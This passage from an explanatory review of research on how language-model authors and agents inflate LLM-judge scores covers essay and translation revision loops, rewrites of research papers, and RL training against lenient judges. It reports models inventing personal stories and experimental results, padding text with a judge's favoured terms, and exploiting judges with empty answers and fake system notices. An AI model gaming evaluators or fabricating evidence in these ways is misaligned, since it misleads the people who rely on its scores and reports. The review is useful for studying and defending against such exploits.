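The judge repeated its earlier request for more reflection, asking how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author changed some words in the opening and added two sentences after the joke. One said that building trust and inspiring people was important, which the essay had already made clear. The other claimed that the experience had influenced the student's leadership style ever since. The depth score rose from 7 to 9.

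The rubric allows a 9 or 10 only for original reflection that emerges from the events, and a 4 to 6 for a simple restatement of a belief. The new ending looks much more like a restatement, but Pan and colleagues don't report a human score for this revision, so it can't count as a confirmed exploit.

In the third revision, the author appears to have resubmitted the same text word for word, yet the judge lowered depth from 9 to 8 and details from 9 to 7. If the judge's scores for identical text can differ by two points, some of the earlier two-point rise in depth could be random variation.

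The judge's next feedback was to add more reflection and specifics about how the student had won the team's trust. The author added only the reflection, possibly because it had no facts to draw on. GPT-4 invented facts when it had the same problem. Its printed trajectory starts from an essay about happiness with no personal stories. After feedback to add some, GPT-4 made up a lonely semester at college during which a line from Seneca had helped, and the depth score again rose from 7 to 9. The next version added a best friend named Lisa, and all five scores reached 10.

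Human raters who see only the finished essay can't tell that Lisa is invented. They too may have given essays credit for such stories, which could explain some of the later rise in GPT-4's human scores. An applicant couldn't honestly submit the essay that mentions Lisa, so even the human scores may not reflect a serious fault.

### Was it the essay or the conversation?

Most of the inflation seems to have come from the conversation that the author and online judge shared. The offline judge was a fresh copy of GPT-3.5, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. If GPT-3.5 had a fixed bias toward longer essays or endings with a moral that explained the inflation, the offline judge's scores would have risen too.

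This inference rests on averages, and a judge that gave almost every essay the same score would also stay close to a fairly flat curve of human scores. The offline judge may therefore not have been good at telling better revisions from worse ones.

The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of optimisation. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts on maths answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. The misleading features were in the answers themselves, and they also misled judges that hadn't been used in training. But Zhou changed the models' weights, which a refinement loop doesn't do.

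The four history settings make the essay result harder to interpret:

| | Judge sees one round | Judge sees three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees one round | Clear gap between judge and humans | Gap not statistically significant |
| Author sees three rounds | Gap not statistically significant | Larger gap than with one round each |

A judge that saw three rounds of history clearly inflated its scores only when the author saw the same three rounds, so a longer history does not seem to be enough on its own to make a judge lenient. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way. They also point out that the opening message that gives each copy its role takes up a smaller share of the prompt as the conversation grows.

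The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. Each setting had only 23 starting essays, and a gap can be significant in one setting and not in another even if the two gaps are almost the same size. Pan and colleagues don't report a test of whether the gaps differ between settings. Separating the histories is a plausible remedy, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

### Do earlier scores pull later ones up?

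A simpler explanation might be anchoring, the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested for it in eight judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers also told the judges that the text was a revision and gave them its attempt number and a previous score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

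Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.025. Across all the judges, the average drop was 0.28 for creative writing and 0.05 for code review.

Earlier scores can therefore affect later ones, but in this experiment they lowered the later scores, while in the essay experiment the scores rose. In a loop that begins with low scores, a pull towards earlier scores would slow the rise. Anchoring might explain why the online judge's scores stayed high after the human scores had fallen, but this is a guess, because Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high previous scores.

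It isn't clear whether the value of a previous score affects the new one. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when the note said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it included a previous score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the fact that the text had failed before. On a summarisation task, though, higher previous scores did lead to higher new ones.

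A second test used categories instead of scores, so the earlier verdict could be too lenient as well as too strict. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages into three classes according to whether they followed the rules for a messaging campaign. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it agreed with the wrong label 18.7% of the time, up from 11.4%. This makes it more plausible that one generous verdict could lead to another, but the figures combine lenient and strict labels, so they don't confirm it.

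Judges may also expect revisions to be better. In *MaRGen* (2025), one model writes market research reports and another reviews them. The reviewer's scores rose from round to round, and the paper warns that this expectation could be the reason. The reports did improve, though, at least on a brief human inspection.

Direct tests give the idea little support. In Ye and colleagues' tests, showing a judge how an answer had been revised changed its score by only a few percent, up or down. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' creative writing task, describing a text as a revision lowered GPT-4.1's score. Neither anchoring nor an expectation of progress fully explains why the GPT-3.5 scores rose, or why the rise seemed to depend on the author and judge seeing the same history.

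### Scores that rise because the loop keeps the winners

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that score inflation grew as a model repeatedly revised its own work. The model translated a text, listed its own errors and revised the translation, and at each step it was given only the latest version or the latest feedback. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, translated 100 texts per language from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English.

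Xu and colleagues measured self-bias, which is how much a model overrates its own work on average:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Qᵢ)

Sᵢ is the model's score for its translation of text i, Qᵢ is the independent score, and n is the number of texts. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum of −25. For most of the experiment, Qᵢ was a BLEURT score adjusted to match the distribution of human scores. BLEURT is an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference.

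They also had a graduate student rate 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before any revision and again after ten. The student found no measurable improvement in quality, but the self-bias grew:

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

GPT-3.5's bias started so close to the maximum of 25 that it had little room to grow. A single rater is also a much weaker check than the three per essay in the college essay experiment, although BLEURT showed no improvement either.

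In one example, a Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes." Over two revisions, it changed "at this point" to "currently" and then "presently," and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated," but it kept the rats and the contradiction. GPT-4's own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

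At least part of this growth occurred because the loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Suppose a judge gives drafts of equal quality a 6, 7 or 8 at random. The first draft will get a 7 on average. After ten revisions, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the eleven drafts has received an 8 and the loop has kept it. The expected score has risen by almost a point even though the quality is the same.

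Xu and colleagues got a similar result without any revision. They had a model produce several translations of the same sentence and pick the one it scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

In Pan and colleagues' loop, every revision replaced the previous essay, whether or not its score had improved, so selecting high-scoring drafts can't explain the essay results. Scores can therefore be inflated in at least two ways. A judge can score more leniently as a shared conversation goes on, or a loop can keep the drafts that the judge happens to overrate. Using a fresh judge at every step might prevent the first problem but wouldn't prevent the second.

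In the translation experiment, the revisions by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini became more fluent and easier to understand according to UniEval, another automatic metric, even though they were no better as translations. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba could easily mistake this fluency for accuracy.

The models also preferred their own style. Xu and colleagues gave them 100 translations from another system and told them to paraphrase without trying to improve the text. The quality fell, but the models' self-bias increased. An agent may therefore gain from self-preference when it starts with someone else's text, because its first revision replaces the original style with its own. People wrote the college essays, so this could have affected their scores, but the effect was probably small, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 would presumably have the same preference and its scores stayed close to the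 human ones.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. One late revision mostly changed adjectives and section labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering." GPT-4o nevertheless described the new version as an advance in empathy and cultural insight.

A text can improve even when its score is inflated. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, a model had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its fifth revisions. Its own estimate of its success rose much faster, but the texts also improved, so those rounds don't count as in-context reward hacking.

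### Tweets that become more toxic

Pan, Jones and colleagues studied an agent whose goal was to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent could read its earlier tweets before writing new ones. Without being asked to, it made the tweets more controversial, which increased engagement but also toxicity.

In this experiment, the goal left out toxicity, so the agent could raise its score without exploiting a judge's mistake. The people were simulated, so the experiment can't establish how real users would have responded. It is still relevant to the essay results because in both cases an agent found a harmful way to raise a score through feedback alone. Pan, Jones and colleagues argue that testing a model on a fixed set of questions would miss this behaviour, because it emerges only when earlier outputs influence later ones.

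### Evidence from newer models

The essay experiment's result still depends on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were available by 2023. No replication with models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up among recent preprints.

The closest recent study is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data science projects and graded the projects of all seven. A writer produced a project with working code and a short paper, received scores and comments on 26 rubric items, and revised the project twice. Alexander ran each of the 49 combinations of writer and grader three times.

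The average score rose from 59% to 76%, but much of this would probably have happened without the grader's feedback. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often presented made-up data as real until a grader pointed it out, writers that revised without feedback averaged 74%, and those that received it averaged 78%. The six models other than the writer gave these scores, so they don't include any bonus for a model's own work. About half of the score changes in the third round were also too small to mean much, because they were smaller than the difference between a grader's repeated scores for the same project.

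Models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other six models did. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Opus 5.5. Models that scored their own projects generously also tended to score other models' projects generously, so the 9 points don't measure self-preference alone.

Unlike the essay experiment, Alexander's loop started the writer in a new session each round, with its files and the latest feedback but without the earlier conversation, and had no human ratings of the revised projects. Without those ratings, the study can't establish whether the graders' scores rose faster than the projects' quality.

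Using several models as graders doesn't fully solve this, because they may miss the same faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only one of them, simulated data, substantially changed the scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that if the judge that gives feedback and the judge that scores the revision make the same mistakes, those mistakes will count as improvement. Its revision experiments therefore used a program to check maths answers and compliance with explicit instructions. Essays have no answer key, so repeating the college essay experiment with current models would again require human raters.

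## What do agents exploit when they revise papers, prompts and their own long-running work?

Research papers have no answer key either, but researchers have a practical reason to please a language-model judge, since AAAI, a large AI conference, supplied machine-written reviews alongside the human ones in 2026. Four studies from that year had a model revise papers and an AI reviewer (an LLM judge that writes a review and gives a score) rate the new versions. Scores rose in all four studies, in at least some settings, but their findings differ on whether the papers got better.

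### A single rewrite

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading conference. An AI reviewer scored each paper from 1 to 10 and listed its strengths and weaknesses. A second model then rewrote the whole paper once, using the review and the paper's source file, at a cost of about 25 cents. The reviewer then scored the new PDF. They call this "paper laundering" because the rewriting model can't run experiments and so has no new findings to add.

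Four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5) made 24 conditions. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.45 points, a statistically significant increase in nearly every condition. On the reviewers' scale, 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 means just above it, so the gain covers a little under a quarter of that distance. The AI reviewers' general leniency distorts scores more. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 6.1, while human reviewers' averaged 4.3.

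Something in the new text raised the score, since neither explanation from the essay and translation experiments fits this result. The reviewer saw only the finished paper, so it shared no conversation with the author. Each paper was rewritten only once, so there was no high-scoring draft to select.

Three of the four prompts differ mainly in wording. They set a higher score from ICLR reviewers as the model's primary goal, then give ordinary editing advice, such as fixing each weakness and clarifying confusing passages. The other prompt also instructs the model to phrase the paper so that it works as a "jailbreak" against AI reviewers, without giving them explicit instructions or changing the technical content. The six conditions with that prompt are deliberate attacks. The other 18 are closer to unprompted exploits, but they don't fully test for unprompted behavior because their prompts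 request a better score as well as a better paper.

Baumann and colleagues graph the gain for each prompt but don't print the numbers, and their figure of 0.45 is the average across all four prompts. The ordinary prompts must also have raised scores, since nearly every condition showed a significant rise. Even if the jailbreak prompt had raised scores by 0.90, twice the average, the other three would have averaged a gain of 0.30.

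### Hedges, emphasis and invented experiments

Baumann and colleagues counted the words each rewrite added and removed. They report these counts for the 60 papers together, not separately for each prompt.

| Type of word | Examples | Added per paper | Removed per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "may", "suggests" | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Emphasis | "strong", "robust" | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| Transitions | "however", "therefore" | 43.9 | 47.1 |
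| Academic filler | "novel", "framework" | 218.9 | 223.7 |

Baumann and colleagues describe the first row as a 78% increase, but that figure compares hedging words added with hedging words removed. The average paper gained 23 hedging words, which could be few compared with the number it already had.

The prompts probably explain the extra hedging, which is surprising if judges reward confidence. The rewriting prompts call for appropriately scoped claims, and according to the reviewer's prompt, authors deserve credit for being upfront about limitations. A model that adds "may" and "suggests" is following its instructions, and the reviewer may be following its own if it rewards those words. But the counts can't show which words raised the score, because nobody tested each kind of change separately.

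Baumann and colleagues also read five of the rewrites whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic. Abstracts sounded more confident, introductions claimed more contributions, and conclusions made the results seem more relevant. Some changes were much worse. One paper gained a section on tests of different parameter settings with invented accuracy figures, another gained a theorem without a proof, and a third gained generic answers to hypothetical reviewer questions. One arguably useful addition was a section on societal impact in a paper about making undetectable deepfakes.

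Invented results exploit a different weakness from extra emphasis. A reviewer that rewards a made-up experiment credits evidence it can't check, and a human who read only the PDF could make the same mistake. The same problem arose when GPT-4 invented a best friend for a college essay. The paper-revision prompts encouraged invention by asking the model to add comparisons the reviewer had requested, although it had no way to run them.

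The five inspected papers all had large gains, so fabrication may be less common in the rest. Baumann and colleagues' argument that the papers didn't improve rests on the word counts and this small inspection, not on ratings by human reviewers. Some rewrites may well have been easier to read.

### How many scores would have risen anyway?

AI reviewers often give the same paper a different score when they read it again, so some scores will rise even if nobody edits the paper. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured how often this happens using 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a shared submission system for language-processing conferences. About a third of the papers had been unsuccessful.

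In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper, and a second copy of the model chose one type of edit from a list and used it to address one criticism. A third copy checked that the edit was of an allowed type and that the passage it replaced was in the paper. The loop applied every edit that passed this check, whether or not the score had risen, so it didn't select for lucky scores.

The constrained setting allowed only superficial edits. The default setting used a prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues, and the adversarial setting allowed the editor to fabricate evidence. The table shows each paper's overall score (from 1 to 5) before the first edit and after the tenth round.

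| Setting | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, reviewed again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Constrained | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial edits, but also for 27% of papers with no edits, so the difference of nine percentage points is a better estimate of the edits' effect. With edits, the share of papers whose scores fell was also about six percentage points lower. The overall effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

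The baseline is so high because the reviewer often gives the same paper different scores. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper three times with the same prompt, and the three scores differed for 79% of the papers. Much of this variation will look like progress in any study that reports only how many scores went up.

The most common edits in the constrained and default settings were clarifications, which explain an existing point without adding information. The constrained editor also often restructured passages. In the adversarial setting, the editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, but this worked no better than superficial editing.

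The labels on the two editor prompts in Hatzel and colleagues' paper may have been swapped, so it is unclear exactly what the constrained editor was asked to do. In the prompt printed for the default setting, the editor is told to "game" the review with minor edits. The prompt printed for the constrained setting closely resembles Baumann and colleagues' version, which Hatzel and colleagues say they adapted for the default setting. The editor was told to pursue a higher score in both settings, so neither shows what an agent does when asked only for a better paper.

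Clarifying and restructuring can also make a paper better. Hatzel and colleagues didn't have human reviewers read the edited versions, and they leave open whether the gains count as gaming. They also didn't test whether the gains hold with a different AI reviewer. Since Qwen was both editor and reviewer, part of the gain could come from replacing the authors' style with Qwen's own, as in Xu and colleagues' paraphrased translations.

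### Nine hours of revision

Rewriting the text can't do much for a paper with weak experiments, so *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent each paper's code and let it run new experiments, add comparisons with other methods and search the literature. The agent worked on 25 papers that ICLR had rejected and five borderline acceptances. It revised each paper five times, which took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper. The agent kept all its earlier drafts, results and reviews and could see its scores, while the AI reviewer read only the current version.

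One of these papers is about backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in an image makes a model fail. The trigger covers a tenth of the image, which would also harm the output of a model without a backdoor. The revised paper attributes 30.4 percentage points of the 76.4% loss in image quality to covering part of the image and 46.0 to the backdoor. If the measurements are sound, this breakdown is an improvement that rewording could not have produced. The AI reviewer praised the breakdown but complained that a perfect score for detecting the attack rested on only 15 test cases.

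The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning the novelty or importance of the idea. This is some evidence that it wasn't winning the reviewer over with rhetoric, because claims of novelty are easy to inflate. However, the agent also had instructions to leave the central idea alone and record such criticisms as unresolved. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 remaining novelty objections that cited earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections.

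The headline gain of 1.16 points is less reliable. The AI reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53, but taking the best of five scores can inflate the gain by chance, as in Xu and colleagues' translation loop.

Vats and colleagues print every score for ten randomly chosen papers, which makes it possible to see how much this matters:

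| Version | Average score for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

The gain is 1.3 points if each paper's best revision counts, but only 0.5 if the last one does. One paper started at 7 and then scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7, so five revisions never raised it above its starting score. Another went from 6 to 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4. An agent that records only its best score would see no setbacks in either case and could carry on for hours without making progress.

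The later revisions score higher on average than the originals, so selection doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Vats and colleagues ran the agent without reviews, but with the same instruction to criticise its own work in every round, the reviewer's scores rose much less. Reviews may point to real problems that the agent would otherwise miss, or they may reveal what this particular reviewer scores highly.

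### What a second AI reviewer can show

Vats and colleagues also scored the revisions with Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system whose reviews the agent never saw, to test whether the agent had only learned to please one reviewer. Its average score rose from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best revisions. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved.

It helps to split each reviewer's score into parts. Suppose a revision changes the true quality by ΔQ, the errors that both reviewers share by ΔB, and each reviewer's own errors by ΔU:

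ΔS₁ = ΔQ + ΔB + ΔU₁

ΔS₂ = ΔQ + ΔB + ΔU₂

The agent gets feedback from the first reviewer, which it can use to increase U₁, but none from the second. A rise in U₂ is therefore good evidence that the agent did more than exploit the first reviewer's peculiarities. But the rise could come from ΔQ, ΔB or both. For example, if both reviewers overrate papers with more tables, adding tables will raise both scores.

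Even the first conclusion is not certain, because luck could have raised Stanford Reviewer's average too if its own scores determined which revision counted as best. In the sample of ten papers, its score rose for seven, fell for two and stayed the same for one. It also scored only the revisions that began with feedback from human reviewers, not those based on the agent's self-criticism, so we can't tell from its scores whether the extra gain from human reviews was real.

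Baumann and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much error AI reviewers share. On the 60 papers in their data, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49. GPT-5.1's correlation with individual human reviewers was 0.26, and Claude's was 0.12. This gap is weaker evidence of shared bias than it appears, because the human scores are very noisy. Two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14, so no AI reviewer could match them closely.

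The standard correction for this noise is to divide by the square root of the correlation between humans, which is 0.37. This gives estimates of how closely each model follows the judgement that human reviewers share, about 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and 0.32 for Claude. If the two models had only this judgement in common, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.70 × 0.32, or 0.23. The actual correlation is about twice that, so the models seem to agree partly on things that human reviewers don't respond to. These could be shared biases, or real features of a paper that people overlook. With only 60 papers, the estimate is very uncertain.

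The reviewers in Vats and colleagues' study track human judgement better. On ICLR papers, the rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.57 for the main reviewer and 0.51 for Stanford Reviewer. But nobody had revised those papers to raise an AI reviewer's score. Such optimisation can matter a lot, as it did for Zhou's maths answers, which also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training.

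### What human readers preferred

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a paper to raise the number of citations it is likely to receive. It is the only one of the four studies that asked people to compare revised papers with the originals, and the people who did so usually preferred the revisions.

The system first builds a score that predicts citations. One model proposes a list of questions about a paper, another scores thousands of papers on them, and a regression tests how well those scores predict citations a year later. The system keeps the best list, modifies it and tests the new version. The final list has over 60 questions, ranging from technical correctness to whether the paper has a memorable message.

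A rewriting model then edits the paper in small pieces to raise its average score on these questions. It has instructions to leave the results alone, and the program blocks changes to tables. The search runs for up to 120 steps and keeps the highest-scoring version. With OpenAI's o3, this raised the average for borderline papers by 3.33 points on a ten-point scale.

In the human test, researchers and engineers who had a machine-learning PhD or were working towards one compared 364 papers with their revised versions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%), and the revision received about 74% of the individual votes. All three preferred the revision in 174 pairs and the original in 12.

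The human ratings are much better evidence of improvement than agreement between two AI reviewers, because the raters weren't language models and took no part in the optimisation. By the definition used here, most of these revisions don't count as in-context reward hacking. The judge may still have exaggerated the size of the improvement, since the raters chose between two versions and didn't score them on the judge's ten-point scale. Without the citation-based questions, the gain for borderline papers fell from 3.33 points to 1.24. Zhao and colleagues report human ratings only for the full system, so it isn't clear whether readers would notice this difference.

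People can also prefer a well-written paper that rewriting has made less accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model might have changed a technical description despite its instructions, and a rater who saw only two versions of the text would have trouble noticing. No one tested whether the revisions attract more citations. A question that predicts citations for papers in general may stop doing so once a model rewrites papers to score well on it.

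The findings from APRES and paper laundering could both be correct. APRES protects the results and makes local edits, so the model can do little except improve the writing. The laundering prompts ask the model to fill gaps in the research without giving it any way to do so, which encourages it to invent things. Nobody has asked readers about the laundered papers, so they might also prefer many of them.

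The other three studies have human ratings only for the original papers. These ratings help measure how closely an AI reviewer agrees with people on ordinary papers, but they can't show whether a revision improved a paper.

### Prompts full of the judge's favourite terms

In Wahi's contract case, a stock preamble of standard terms raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. This increase isn't comparable to a rise of 0.45 points in a paper's score, because if most explanations score just below the pass mark, a small bonus for the right vocabulary can push a large share of them over it.

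This case is a clearer example of an unprompted exploit than paper laundering, because nobody told the optimiser to influence the judge through wording. But the evidence is thinner. It comes from one author's field report, with small test suites and most experiments run only once. The report shows that an optimiser can find a judge's preferred vocabulary, but not how often this happens.

Wahi's report also describes gains from leaked answer files. Leaked answers can raise results even when the judge is unbiased, because the agent no longer has to solve the problem. So these gains, like the gain from the program that filled in missing scores, aren't examples of judge bias.

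### Instructions, changes and checks

| Source | What the agent was told | What it changed | Change in the score it pursued | Independent check of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, three ordinary prompts | Fix every weakness, with a higher score as the primary goal | Hedging, emphasis and framing; some invented results | Average rise of 0.45 out of 10 across all four prompts | No human ratings; the researchers read five rewrites |
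| Baumann and colleagues, jailbreak prompt | The same, plus bias AI reviewers through wording | Not reported separately | Included in the average above | No human ratings |
| Hatzel and colleagues, constrained setting | Raise the score with superficial edits only | Clarifications and restructured passages | Rose for 36% of papers, compared with 27% without edits | None |
| Vats and colleagues | Address every concern in the review | Code, experiments and text | Rise of 1.16 for each paper's best revision | A second AI reviewer saw a rise of 0.65; no human ratings |
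| Zhao and colleagues | Improve the presentation without changing the results | Wording and structure | Rise of 3.33 out of 10 for borderline papers with o3 | Human raters preferred 79% of revisions by majority |
| Wahi | Improve the agent's instructions | A stock preamble of the judge's preferred terms | Pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | Precision in finding problems didn't change; nobody checked the explanations separately |

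## Why is one weakness found and another missed?

The agents in the last two sections raised their scores with extra detail, a judge's favourite terms and sometimes invented evidence. None of them gave the judge a plain order, although such orders worked about two-thirds of the time on the weakest judge that Maloyan and Namiot tested. So the size of a weakness doesn't predict whether an agent will use it. According to Lyu and colleagues, how often the agent writes the relevant pattern in the first place also matters.

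### Exposure

An agent benefits from a judge's error only if it produces a pattern that triggers the error and the judge then rewards it. Propensity is how often the agent produces the pattern before any optimisation. The false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts that pattern when the answer is wrong or empty. Exposure is the product of the two:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

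Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent pads 30% of its essay drafts, and the judge rewards the padding 20% of the time. The exposure is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so the judge rewards padding in about one draft in 17. The same agent writes an instruction to the judge in 0.01% of its drafts, and the judge obeys 66% of the time, so the instruction works in about one draft in 15,000.

The instruction is more than three times as likely as padding to sway the judge, but the judge is exposed to padding about 900 times as often. Even if the instruction worked every time it appeared, it would succeed in only one of 10,000 attempts. Over five independent revisions, padding has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.03% for the instruction.

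The 0.01% figure is invented but plausible. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from an ordinary small model for 14 cheating patterns and found 19 examples in total, or 0.011%.

### Fourteen planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge saw the correct answer next to the model's answer and either accepted or rejected the model's answer. Its verdict was the only reward. The training method, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each problem and adjusted the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

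Each of the 14 patterns replaces the whole answer and contains no real maths. Some are almost empty, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Others claim that the answer is correct, and a few are prompt injections, such as a fake system notice that every check must pass. A judge given the correct answer should reject all of them, but many judges don't. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers made only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. General Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of the problems in one maths dataset.

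Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's false-positive rates by submitting every pattern as the answer to 471 problems. The model's natural propensity to produce each pattern was too low for training to reinforce it, so they raised it by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the model. A pattern that was rare in one version was therefore common in another, while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

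The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges, including three runs with no planted patterns. The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five of those 12 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure measured before training remained useful for at least the first exploit. This was not guaranteed, even though training reinforces whatever the model produces and the judge rewards, because the rates could have changed enough during training to make the initial measurement useless. However, the 12 runs started from only three versions of the model, so they are not 12 independent tests.

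Six further runs, each with its own starting model, largely address this. Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns in each run, chosen so that the model wrote one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair. Exposure is the expected number of accepted answers among the 256 the model writes in each training step.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected accepted answers per step | Result |
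|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Exploited first, at step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Exploited later, at step 50 |
| 3 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
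| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In the third pair, the model wrote the fake system notice more often than the claim about theorems, but the judge accepted the notice only a third as often. A plain false claim can therefore become the first exploit even when the model also writes a prompt injection.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the model's ordinary answers, and the judge it was built from scored 93.3%. With hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

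### Timing and difficulty

Patterns with higher exposure also took off sooner. Lyu and colleagues fitted this relationship to the first exploits in the main runs, where t is the training step and x is the expected number of accepted answers per step:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

At x = 2 the formula predicts exploitation at about step 138, and at x = 4 at about step 67. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as it would if a pattern needed a fixed number of rewards before it was exploited. The actual number of rewards varied from 234 to 804, so a fixed number is only an approximation. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

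High exposure did not lead to exploitation on easy problems, where some patterns had an expected 9.4 accepted answers per step and still didn't spread. All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred only on the hard set in seven pairs and only on the easy set in none.

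The way GRPO calculates rewards can explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets an advantage, the weight that training gives it, of:

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When most honest answers already earn the reward, an exploit does little better than the average answer. On hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was only 0.7. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

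A pattern therefore gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's average answer. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern and predicted from exposure that the fake system notice would win, but it never spread. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, only slightly more often than it accepted the model's ordinary answers (26%).

### When another pattern takes over

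Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues ran each of the first two pairs of patterns in the table twice. In three of those four runs, the pattern that lost at first spread later and had replaced the winner by step 300.

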